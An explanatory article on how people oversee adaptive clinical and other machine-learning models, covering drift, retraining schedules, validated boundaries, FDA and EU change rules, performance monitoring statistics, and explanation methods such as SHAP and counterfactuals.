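# Human oversight of adaptive AI: the information operators need to keep a model within validated boundaries

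## Adaptive AI systems and the people who oversee them

An adaptive AI system is one that changes after people have begun to use it. Its model, the way it processes data or its settings may change, either continuously or in separate updates. Human oversight means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. To do that, they need to know roughly how it behaves, which they learn largely from experience. A doctor who has used a diagnostic program for a year has learned when to rely on it, but some of what she learned may no longer hold after an update.

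In medicine, this difficulty is called "the update problem". Regulators designed their procedures for products that stay the same after approval, such as drugs, so the procedures do not suit a program that keeps learning. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, argue that the focus on regulators has obscured how the same changes affect doctors and patients.

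### Fixed and adaptive models

A machine-learning model uses numerical parameters to turn inputs, such as a patient's age and pulse, into an output, such as a risk. Developers set these parameters by fitting the model to past cases. In a fixed system, which Hatherley and Sparrow call "locked", the parameters do not change after deployment, so the same inputs keep giving the same output. In an adaptive system, the parameters can change. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that two patients with identical values can then get different predicted risks only because they came on different dates.

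An adaptive system can adjust a wearable device to its wearer's body or fit a hospital's model to its own patients. The more pressing reason to want adaptation is that a fixed model tends to get worse as conditions change.

### Drift

Drift is a change, after deployment, in the data a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines a dataset shift as a difference between the training data and the test data in the joint probability distribution P(x, y), where x is the inputs and y is the correct output. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), either factor can change. P(x) changes when the mix of patients changes, and P(y | x) changes when the same kind of patient has different outcomes than before. The second change happened with EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery that soon went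 out of date because surgical results improved quickly.

The data a model receives often changes for ordinary reasons. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a hospital that changes its records software, so the model receives the same facts in a different format. A poor district may become wealthier, which changes the diseases its patients have. Or a celebrity may fall ill with a rare condition, leading many worried people to ask for tests.

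The damage this does varies widely. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined six years of data on a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,288 more false alarms. The study found no significant drift before the pandemic. Most of the fall seems to have happened because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. With error rates held at their first-year values, that change alone would lower the share to about 15%. So the algorithm had hardly become worse at sorting patients, but a high score now indicated a lower risk than before.

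A simulation at an Australian hospital shows a similar gap. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on visits from the next six years. They measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted. Without updates, the model averaged 0.875, slightly better than in training. But its forecast of the number of beds needed, almost exact in training, was off by 7.4 beds a day, an error that someone monitoring only AUROC would have missed.

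Retraining cut the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds and raised the AUROC to about 0.89. Quarterly retraining did no better than half-yearly retraining, and the bed error still rose gradually over the years under both schedules. Williams and colleagues note that each retraining used all earlier data, so a large but recent change may carry little weight. The schedule mattered more for the children's emergency model in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. The AUROC of the fixed version fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. Fortnightly and monthly retraining forecast beds about as well as weekly retraining, but the other schedules did significantly worse. A retraining interval chosen at one hospital therefore can't safely be assumed to suit another.

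Updating a model with new training data sometimes lowers its accuracy, and Hatherley adds that even the order in which the algorithm receives the data can substantially alter the result. Hatherley and Sparrow describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model overwrites what it had learned before and suddenly performs badly. Somebody therefore has to check whether the newest version is better than earlier ones.

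### Three ways of updating

Hatherley lists three ways of updating, with Jenkins and colleagues as his source.

In conventional updating, nobody monitors performance systematically. The developer collects data and issues a new version after a user complains or an occasional audit finds a problem. The second version of EuroSCORE appeared about 13 years after the first. Conventional updates can also follow a calendar, so a regular schedule does not by itself show that anyone checks the model between updates.

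Dynamic updating adds continuous monitoring, in which staff or software track performance and look for drift and bias. Updates remain separate events, each with a version before and a version after. The developer still gathers training data case by case.

Continuous updating routinely revises a model with new data, both to improve it and to keep it current. This shortens the delay between a change in the world and a change in the model, but it makes testing difficult. Jenkins and colleagues observe that if a model changes with every new case, only the next case is left to test each version on. They suggest comparing every prediction with its outcome as the outcomes come in, and validating the updating system as a whole instead of each version it produces. They also concede that methods for validating such models are lacking.

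### Change over time and divergence between sites

Hatherley and Sparrow call change over time "diachronic evolution". For example, a doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. "Synchronic variation" is the difference between copies of one product in use at the same time. If the doctor entered those findings at a second hospital that has the same program under the same name, she might get a different diagnosis again.

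Copies of a model diverge when each learns from local data, because hospitals differ in their patients, procedures and record-keeping, and small differences in training data can have large effects. If the manufacturer sends the same update to every site, the copies change over time but stay the same as each other. Manufacturers can sometimes get the same result from local data through federated learning, in which the copies train jointly while each hospital keeps its own records. However, many clinics may be unable to afford the computing equipment and common data formats this requires, and some patients can receive worse care than a locally fitted model would have given them.

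Hatherley and Sparrow accept that clinicians already cope with differences in equipment and customs between hospitals, and with constant changes in medicine, but they argue that an adaptive system may change faster than clinicians can adjust. Divergence also makes good results at one hospital less reassuring, because they are weak evidence about a copy elsewhere that has been learning from other patients for two years.

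### Who decides what

The people around an adaptive system make different decisions. The operator, or user, works with the system's outputs or runs it day to day, and decides how to handle each case. The supervisor decides whether to keep the system in use, update it, return it to an earlier version or stop it. The developer decides how to build and retrain the model, and therefore what an update contains. The regulator decides whether the product may be sold and what may change afterwards. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* describes changes to permit, anticipate, monitor or constrain.

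Organisations divide these roles in different ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist is the operator, and she overrides a wrong output and corrects the report. Several people share the supervisor's work. A safety officer reviews patterns across many cases, a committee restricts the program to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it gets wrong and reports to the vendor. One person can also hold two roles, as the radiologist does when she both uses the program and checks it.

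### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues split oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually checking a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention means responding to a risk that monitoring reveals, by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating the case or having the model retrained. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the presence of a person with the right job title is not enough.

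Monitoring can be treated as a problem of signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to act on. For this to work, the cues have to be available in time, and the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person also needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and there must be a feasible action that addresses the risk without unacceptable drawbacks.

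An update can undermine several of these conditions at once. If nobody announces it, the operator lacks a cue that the model has changed. Even if she knows about the update, she may still interpret the new version's outputs based on her experience with the old one. Operators can also intervene in some ways but not others. A nurse, for example, can ignore a score but cannot restore last month's model.

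Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines many cases together and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. Drift often shows only across many cases, so an operator may handle each one sensibly and never notice it. The people who do notice it are too removed from individual cases to help the patient being treated, so information has to pass between the layers in both directions.

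Specialists from several disciplines developed the framework in a seminar, and its support is conceptual. They tested whether it was usable by applying it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. They did not measure whether the framework reduced harm. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at long stretches of passive watching, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Oversight also provides only an illusion of control when the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

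### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and opacity

Transparency, interpretability and explanation are easily confused terms for what overseers might receive. Transparency is the degree to which the people concerned get appropriate information about a system, including its purpose, development and performance. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand from the model itself how it turns inputs into an output. An explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output.

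Sources use the terms transparency, explainability and interpretability differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the US standards institute's risk framework, links transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how", and interpretability with "why", in the sense of what an output means to its user. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the US regulator wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, treats explainability as part of transparency.

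Opacity is the lack of such understanding, and Hatherley adopts two kinds from Søgaard's 2023 article on deep neural networks. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell by inspection how the training data led to the model's parameters, because learning algorithms are so sensitive to small differences in the data. Inference opacity means that experts cannot tell by inspection why a given input leads to a given output, because nobody can hold millions of parameters in mind. Training opacity mostly affects developers, since it makes the result of the next retraining hard to predict, while inference opacity affects operators with every output. Adaptive systems add update opacity, which means that experts cannot say why two versions treat the same input differently.

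A model can drift even if it is easy to read. The veterans' score drifted, although it is a logistic regression, a formula with one fixed weight for each input.

### A hospital example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to score every patient on its wards from 0 to 100 for the risk of deterioration, meaning a move to intensive care or death within the next 24 hours. The model uses age, vital signs and laboratory results, and the software alerts a nurse when the score is 60 or higher. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a real score that predicts the same outcome from similar inputs. Its developers used more than 900,000 admissions to build it.

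Every quarter the vendor retrains the model on the hospital's recent records and installs the new version. Hospital staff track its performance between updates, so the updating is dynamic. The nurse is the operator and decides whether to call a doctor. The head of clinical safety is the supervisor, the vendor is the developer, and the national device regulator has approved the product. A sister hospital runs the same product, retrained on its own patients' records.

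On 31 March, a man's readings give a score of 72, and the nurse gets an alert. On 1 April, after the update, another man with the same readings scores 48, and the nurse gets no alert. The update may have corrected a tendency to raise false alarms, or it may have caused the model to miss a real danger. The nurse cannot tell which from the score, and without an alert she may not look at it.

She and the head of clinical safety have to answer four questions. The first is whether this case is within the validated boundary, meaning the inputs, performance limits and permitted changes for which there is evidence that the model works acceptably. The second is what drove this score, which could be the breathing rate, a blood test or a mistyped reading. The third is what changed between the March and April versions. The fourth is whether the result is plausible, given what an experienced nurse can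 see at the bedside.

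## What a validated boundary is and how to tell when it is crossed

To answer the nurse's first question, somebody has to check inputs, performance and changes separately, because a system can cross one part of its validated boundary while staying inside the other two.

### Inputs, performance and permitted changes

The input boundary describes the cases for which there is evidence. For the ward model, it might cover adults on general wards with a full set of recent vital signs and blood results. A twelve-year-old or an adult with missing blood results would then be outside it. Unless the developer has built in a check, the model may still score both patients, and their scores will look like any others.

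PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft rules from an international group of inspectorates, would require drug manufacturers to write this description down. It would have to cover both common and rare variations in the data, and list known limitations and likely errors. An expert in the manufacturing process would have to approve it before acceptance testing starts.

In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published by Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a breach of the input boundary. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, meaning departures from its manufacturing procedures. The tool's training data came from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. The packaging site's reports lacked words such as "sterile", so the tool rated every deviation there low or medium. Quality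 staff approved the ratings because each one looked plausible. Reviewers discovered that some deviations should have been rated high only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

The performance boundary is a minimum value for a chosen measure. Suppose the hospital requires the model to detect at least 90% of the patients who go on to deteriorate, a share called the model's sensitivity. The hospital also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that flagged every patient would have 100% sensitivity. PIC/S adds that a model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to measure how well its current process works.

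A model's overall detection rate can hide poor performance in a subgroup. A model that detects 900 of 1,000 deteriorating patients meets the 90% limit, but it might have detected 830 of the 900 with healthy kidneys and only 70 of the 100 with kidney disease. For this reason, PIC/S allows separate limits for subgroups and asks for enough test cases in each.

The change boundary covers the modifications the vendor may make without a new approval, and the tests each one has to pass. If nobody approved new inputs, a vendor that adds heart-rhythm data crosses this boundary even if sensitivity rises from 92% to 94%. If doctors change how they treat patients, sensitivity may fall to 85% even though nobody has changed the model and this boundary has not been crossed.

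### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency review such changes ahead of time. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025) contains the current recommendations and replaces a December 2024 version. Congress authorized these plans in 2022, according to FDA's notice of the earlier version. The plans are optional, and the recommendations are not binding.

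A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. FDA staff explained them in a webinar on the December 2024 guidance.

The description should list a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states whether people or software will make each change, and whether it will apply to every site or only some. A manufacturer might retrain the model on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a subgroup of the approved population. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

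The protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the model, and tell users about an update. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.

The impact assessment weighs benefits and risks. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each include one modification, then considers the combined effect of all the modifications.

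The FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan let the manufacturer speed up detection if sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases the system correctly leaves unmarked) stayed above set levels. The manufacturer retrained the model and made image processing 20% faster with statistically equivalent performance, so it needed no new submission. It would need one to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not mention that.

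A change that cannot meet the plan's methods or pass marks also needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. But King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), a law firm's analysis of the December 2024 text, notes that a failed test blocks a change only if the failure is "unresolvable". A failure does not count as unresolvable if the manufacturer's analysis traces it to a cause unrelated to the plan, which leaves the manufacturer some room to explain away its own bad results.

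For the ward model, a plan could allow quarterly retraining on adult patients' records with the same inputs, as long as each version detects at least 90% of deteriorating patients in a fresh test and gives no more false alarms than before. Extending the model to children would need a new submission.

The FDA's approach suits quarterly updates better than continuous ones. Its December 2024 guidance explicitly covered changes that software makes automatically (transcript in Innolitics, *2024 FDA Guidance*, 2024). But according to King & Spalding, the manufacturer still had to validate the entire device for every modification. A model that changes with each new patient could meet that requirement only if the validation were automatic too.

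### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined and documented in advance.

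*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists changes that can trigger a new assessment, such as altering the intended purpose by turning a tool that supports decisions into one that makes them. Retraining within limits the provider set in advance does not trigger one.

Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce the risk of biased outputs from feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. For example, if a nurse responds to an alert and treats the patient in time, the record shows alarming readings followed by no harm. A model retrained on such records may treat those readings as safe.

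None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

### Barring models that learn in use

A regulator can instead forbid models from learning while in use. PIC/S does this in its draft Annex 22 for critical applications in medicine manufacturing, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these applications must be static and give identical outputs for identical inputs.

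The ban applies to continuous learning, but a manufacturer could still retrain a model offline and install the new version. Under the draft, it would have to document the change, decide whether the model needs a new test and justify not running one. A factory could therefore use something like the ward model's quarterly updates.

A ban on adaptive models ensures that the model in use has been tested, but it does not prevent drift. PIC/S therefore also requires regular monitoring of performance and inputs. ISPE, an industry association, objects that the ban would hold back innovation and wants regulators to permit adaptive models that manufacturers have rigorously evaluated.

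Regulators have not settled the question. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on the draft of Annex 22, and EMA (2026) expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. The agency then held a summer workshop whose programme, *Good manufacturing practice*, included the question of how manufacturers could validate adaptive models. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

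### Measuring performance against the limit

Suppose the hospital checks the ward model and finds that it detected 88 of the last 100 patients who deteriorated. That is below 90%, but the model may simply have had an unlucky run of patients. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities that fit the result reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

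where p is the observed share, n is the number of deteriorating patients and z is 1.96. The table applies it to four possible results.

| Deteriorating patients | Detected | 95% interval | Compared with the 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 80.2% to 93.0% | Unclear |
| 1,000 | 880 | 85.8% to 89.9% | Below the limit |
| 100 | 96 | 90.2% to 98.4% | Above the limit |
| 1,000 | 919 | 90.0% to 93.4% | Just above the limit |

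If the model detects 88 of 100 cases, the interval includes 90%, so the result does not show a breach, but the true sensitivity could be as low as 80%, so it does not show that the model is safe either. If the model detects 880 of 1,000 cases, the observed share is the same, but the whole interval is below 90%, which is good evidence of a breach.

The supervisor therefore has to decide in advance what to do with an unclear result. She could keep the model running until there is evidence of a breach, or only as long as there is evidence that it meets the limit. The second rule is stricter. It makes sense for a new version, because the hospital can usually keep the old one while it collects more data. But it could force the hospital to switch off a good model already in use because too few patients had deteriorated to show that the model met the limit.

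Small samples are a particular problem when the model keeps changing. If 100 patients deteriorate each quarter, the hospital needs two and a half years to collect 1,000 cases. By then the vendor has installed ten versions, and the combined result covers a mixture of them.

Frequent checks bring false alarms. If the true sensitivity is exactly 90%, each check has roughly a 2.5% chance of showing a breach by luck, and over twelve independent monthly checks the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Statistical control charts address this problem. For instance, a cumulative sum chart adds up shortfalls over time and signals only when the total passes a set threshold.

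### When outcomes are late or missing

All these calculations need outcomes. The ward model predicts events within 24 hours, so its outcomes should arrive quickly, although staff may take longer to record them. The veterans' risk score predicts events within 90 days. If its developer updated it every quarter, the full results for each version would arrive only after the next version had replaced it.

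Operators never learn some outcomes. If a model raises no alert for a patient who goes home and dies the same day, the hospital may not hear of the death. The miss is then absent from the figures, so the model's sensitivity looks better than it is. In lending, a bank does not find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

Successful treatment can distort the figures in the other direction. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without help, the model gives alerts for 90 of them, and staff prevent deterioration in 30 of those 90. The records then show 70 deteriorations, 60 with an alert and 10 without. Sensitivity appears to be 86%, which is below the limit, although the model identified 90% of the patients in danger.

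A supervisor can fill some of these gaps by having clinicians review a random sample of records. The sample has to include patients who got no alert, because the missed cases are among them. But the review takes time, and clinicians cannot always tell what would have happened without treatment.

### What input monitoring can and cannot replace

Software can check inputs before outcomes are known. It can immediately flag a patient under 18, a missing blood result or a temperature in the wrong units, and tell the nurse that the score is outside the input boundary. PIC/S suggests that a model whose confidence is very low might return "undecided" instead of a prediction. This helps only if the confidence figure is reliable, and models can give high confidence scores for inputs unlike anything in their training data.

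Across many patients, the software compares recent inputs with a reference set, often the training data, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts an input into groups and adds up (a − b) × ln(a/b) for each group, where b is the group's share of the reference data and a is its share now. If patients over 75 go from 30% to 45% of the total, the index is

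0.15 × ln(0.45/0.30) + (−0.15) × ln(0.55/0.70) ≈ 0.097.

By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 count as stable, so the hospital would get no alarm even though the share of older patients had risen by half. Ferrario and Hatherley note that fixed thresholds are often inadequate when conditions keep changing, and that some systems adjust the threshold to the normal variation in the data. But a threshold that follows recent data can shift along with a slow decline and fail to flag it.

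Input monitoring cannot show whether the model's predictions are right. EuroSCORE went out of date as surgical results improved, and a check on inputs would have missed this if patients' readings had stayed the same. Input monitoring can also raise an alarm about a harmless change, such as an influx of patients whom the model handles well. Software that checks each input separately can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

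If the alert rate suddenly halves after an update, that is a reason to investigate even before outcomes arrive. Comparing outputs across sites can also reveal problems, which is how the drug company found its misrated deviations. The supervisor can use input and output checks to decide where to look, but she needs outcomes to know whether sensitivity has fallen below 90%.

### Small losses that add up

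A series of updates can take a model below its limit even if every update passes its test. Suppose the ward model starts with a sensitivity of 95%, and the vendor may release any version that is at most one percentage point worse than the previous one. If each update loses the full point, the sixth takes sensitivity to 89%, below the hospital's limit, and the tenth takes it to 85%.

A fixed baseline prevents this decline. If every version must score within one point of the original, none may fall below 94%, and the second update in the series fails. A test against the 90% limit would also have detected the decline, but only at the sixth update.

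Regulators sometimes approve a new drug because it is not much worse than the current one. After several rounds, the newest drug may be much worse than the first, a problem drug researchers call "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied whether the same thing happens when an automatic procedure approves updates to a model, in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. They treated each proposed update as a statistical test and simulated different approval policies. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that gave no guarantee about error rates.

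This happens partly because some harmful updates pass their tests by chance. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, a vendor that proposes 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Feng, Emerson and Simon designed two policies that account for repeated testing, one limiting the number of bad approvals and the other limiting their proportion. In simulations, both kept bad approvals under control and still let useful updates through. However, the guarantees assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same, and hospitals want adaptive models largely because these change.

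Later work addresses some of these limitations. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models with performance guarantees* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) presents methods that continually adjust a model's predictions, one of which allows for changing conditions. The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the adjusted model can do than the unchanged one. This limit applies to average performance over time, so the adjusted model could still perform badly in a particular month.

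Developers who test many versions on the same patients also learn from each result and may fit the model to the test. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) proposes procedures that correct for this. In the paper's experiments, these procedures approved considerably more useful updates than earlier corrections did, while still controlling the rate of bad approvals.

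The FDA uses a fixed baseline in two places. The first is the impact assessment, which compares each modification with the unmodified device. The second is clearance based on a new device's equivalence to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under its plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version from before those changes, so small losses cannot pass from one product to the next.

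The old version of a model, kept in working order, is a better baseline than its old score alone. Suppose the original ward model scored 95% three years ago but detects 89% of today's patients, and a new version detects 91%. The new version is four points below the original's old score, but two points better than the original on the same current patients. The hospital can make the second comparison only if it or the vendor has kept the original working. It also needs to keep the 90% limit, because a new version could beat an old one that has become very poor and still miss too many patients.

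### Responding to a breach

If a new version fails its test before release, the supervisor can hold the update and leave the current version in use. This is usually the easiest response, but the current version keeps drifting while the vendor works on the next one.

If the fault appears after release, she can restore the old version. The FDA's December 2024 text recommended that manufacturers include a plan for this where applicable, according to King & Spalding. Restoring the old version helps if the update caused the problem. If the patients or treatments have changed, the old version may do even worse, so someone should run it on recent cases first. It may also fail to work with records software the hospital has since changed.

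The hospital can also switch to a fallback, such as a simple score that nurses calculate from vital signs. A fallback needs its own evidence and limits, and staff need enough practice to use it. If the model performs poorly only for patients with kidney disease, the hospital can use the fallback for them and keep the model for everyone else.

Finally, the supervisor can stop the system, which makes sense if it is doing harm and neither an older version nor a fallback would do better. But the hospital may have come to depend on it. If managers reduced nursing rounds because the model was monitoring patients, they need to restore those rounds before anyone switches the model off.

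## Explaining what drives a model's output

The nurse's second question was what drove the patient's score. The head of clinical safety needs to know which readings the model relies on in general.

### One output or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single output. For example, it might attribute most of one patient's score to his low blood pressure. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across many cases, and might show that breathing rate has the largest effect on scores across all patients.

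Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, safety guidance from the University of York, says that operators mostly need local explanations because they have to understand individual decisions, while developers mostly need global ones because they have to predict where the model will go wrong. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, makes a similar distinction in finance between a customer, who wants to know why the bank refused her loan, and a regulator, who wants to know how the bank's model works overall.

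A global explanation can mislead a nurse about an individual patient. For example, blood sugar may have little effect on most patients' scores but account for nearly all of one patient's score.

### Drivers of a score and causes of illness

A driver is an input or internal factor that contributes to a model's output. It does not have to cause the event that the model predicts. Blood lactate often rises when tissues get too little oxygen, so a high reading may raise the ward model's score, but lowering the lactate would not by itself restore the oxygen. Some drivers have even less to do with the illness. If doctors order a blood test only when they are worried, the mere presence of a result can raise the score.

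An explanation based on a model's inputs also cannot include factors that the model was not given. In 2019, women appeared to receive lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, gives this as a case that attribution methods struggle to explain.

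### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. A popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work among partners.

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure and high lactate, and his other readings are typical. The software calculates the score the model would give with and without each of the two unusual readings. To leave a reading out, it substitutes typical values for it.

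| Readings the software includes | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Blood pressure alone | 30 |
| Lactate alone | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the score when the software includes only the inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the amount that input i adds to the inputs already in S. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the result an average over all the orders in which one could add the inputs.

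Two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half. Blood pressure adds 20 points if it comes first (from 10 to 30) and 40 if it comes second (from 20 to 60), so its contribution is 30. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its contribution is 20. The two contributions add up to the 50 points between 10 and 60.

On their own, the blood pressure reading would add 20 points and the lactate reading 10. The other 20 points come from the combination, which the model scores as especially dangerous, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two readings. A nurse who sees only "blood pressure 30, lactate 20" cannot tell that the combination mattered.

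The contributions also depend on which patients supply the typical values. Suppose the software took them from patients in a high-dependency unit, where low blood pressure is common, and the four scores became 35, 40, 50 and 60. Blood pressure would then contribute 7.5 points and lactate 17.5, making lactate the main driver even though the patient and the model are the same. An operator therefore needs to know which patients the software is using for comparison.

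Calculating the values exactly for 20 inputs would require more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates them. Another common method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results.

These methods work less well when inputs are related. Poor circulation can lower blood pressure and raise lactate, so a patient with one abnormal reading often has both. When the software replaces only one of them, it may give the model a combination of values that patients rarely have.

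Cickovic and Serafino simulated data from a simple formula with 50 inputs, fitted four kinds of model, and compared the importance rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true ranking in the formula. Across 500 runs with unrelated inputs, agreement was close to 1, where 1 is perfect. With related inputs, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, although most of the correlations between inputs were weak. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

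The explanations may not always have been at fault for these results. Cickovic and Serafino compared them with the formula behind the data, but a fitted model may have learned to use a related input in place of the true one. An explanation that accurately reported the model's use of that input would not match the formula.

One remedy is to group the related inputs as "circulation" and report a single contribution for them, which would be 50 points in the first example. Versions of SHAP that account for the relations between inputs also exist, but Cickovic and Serafino consider them too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use.

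### Asking what would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. Hatherley quotes a standard example, in which a bank tells an applicant who earned £30,000 that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

The patient's score of 60 is just high enough for an alert. With a typical lactate he would have scored 30, and with a typical blood pressure he would have scored 20, so either change would have prevented the alert. Much smaller changes might also have prevented it. If a blood pressure of 92 instead of 90 would have lowered the score to 59, the nurse learns that the alert was borderline.

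Blood pressure has a Shapley value of 30 points, but the counterfactual of replacing it with a typical value lowers the score by 40, because the extra risk from the combination disappears as well. A nurse who subtracts the Shapley value from the score will therefore get the wrong estimate of what the patient's score would be with typical blood pressure.

With an attribution, the nurse can check the readings that mattered most. If lactate ranks high, she can look for a typing error, a spoiled sample, or signs of poor circulation in the patient. With a counterfactual, she can check whether the alert depends on a reading she doubts. If the blood pressure cuff had slipped and the alert would disappear at a normal pressure, she should measure again before calling a doctor. If the alert would remain, she can call straight away, although neither method establishes that the patient is in danger.

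Anyone with access to the model can verify a counterfactual by entering the changed readings. But many changes can prevent the same alert, and the software has to select which to show. It might report that the patient would have had no alert if he were 20 years younger, which is true but of little use. A counterfactual also describes what would change the model's output, which may not be what would improve the patient's health. For example, a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure would lower his score even if it did not treat the underlying illness.

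### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state its principal reasons in a notice, and these must reflect the real basis of the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these notices to examine how anyone could check whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

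Most tests of an explanation change the model's inputs and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the tester removes the inputs the explanation picked out, and a large fall supports the explanation. For example, if an explanation picks out a patient's blood pressure and removing it lowers the model's score by 40 points, comprehensiveness is 40. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when the tester keeps only those inputs, and a small fall is better. If the score falls by 30 points with blood pressure alone, sufficiency is 30.

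A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give numbers. The tester uses the contributions to predict how the output will change and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = E[(predicted change − actual change)²].

Suppose the tester removes blood pressure, lactate or both, with equal probability. The Shapley contributions predict falls of 30, 20 and 50 points, but the actual falls are 40, 30 and 50. The infidelity is therefore about 67. Contributions of 33.3 and 23.3 would reduce it to about 44, but they would no longer add up to the 50 points being explained. Which explanation is "more faithful" therefore depends on whether one wants the contributions to add up or to predict changes well.

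Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Such conflicts can arise when inputs are duplicated. Suppose the model receives a patient's pulse from both a monitor and the nurse's chart, and either reading is enough to keep the score high. An explanation that names only the monitor does well on sufficiency, because the score stays high with that reading alone, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the score also stays high when that reading is removed.

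Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever picks a test has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. If the nurse suspects that a faulty monitor caused the alert, she needs to know what happens without the monitor's reading, so comprehensiveness is the better test for her question.

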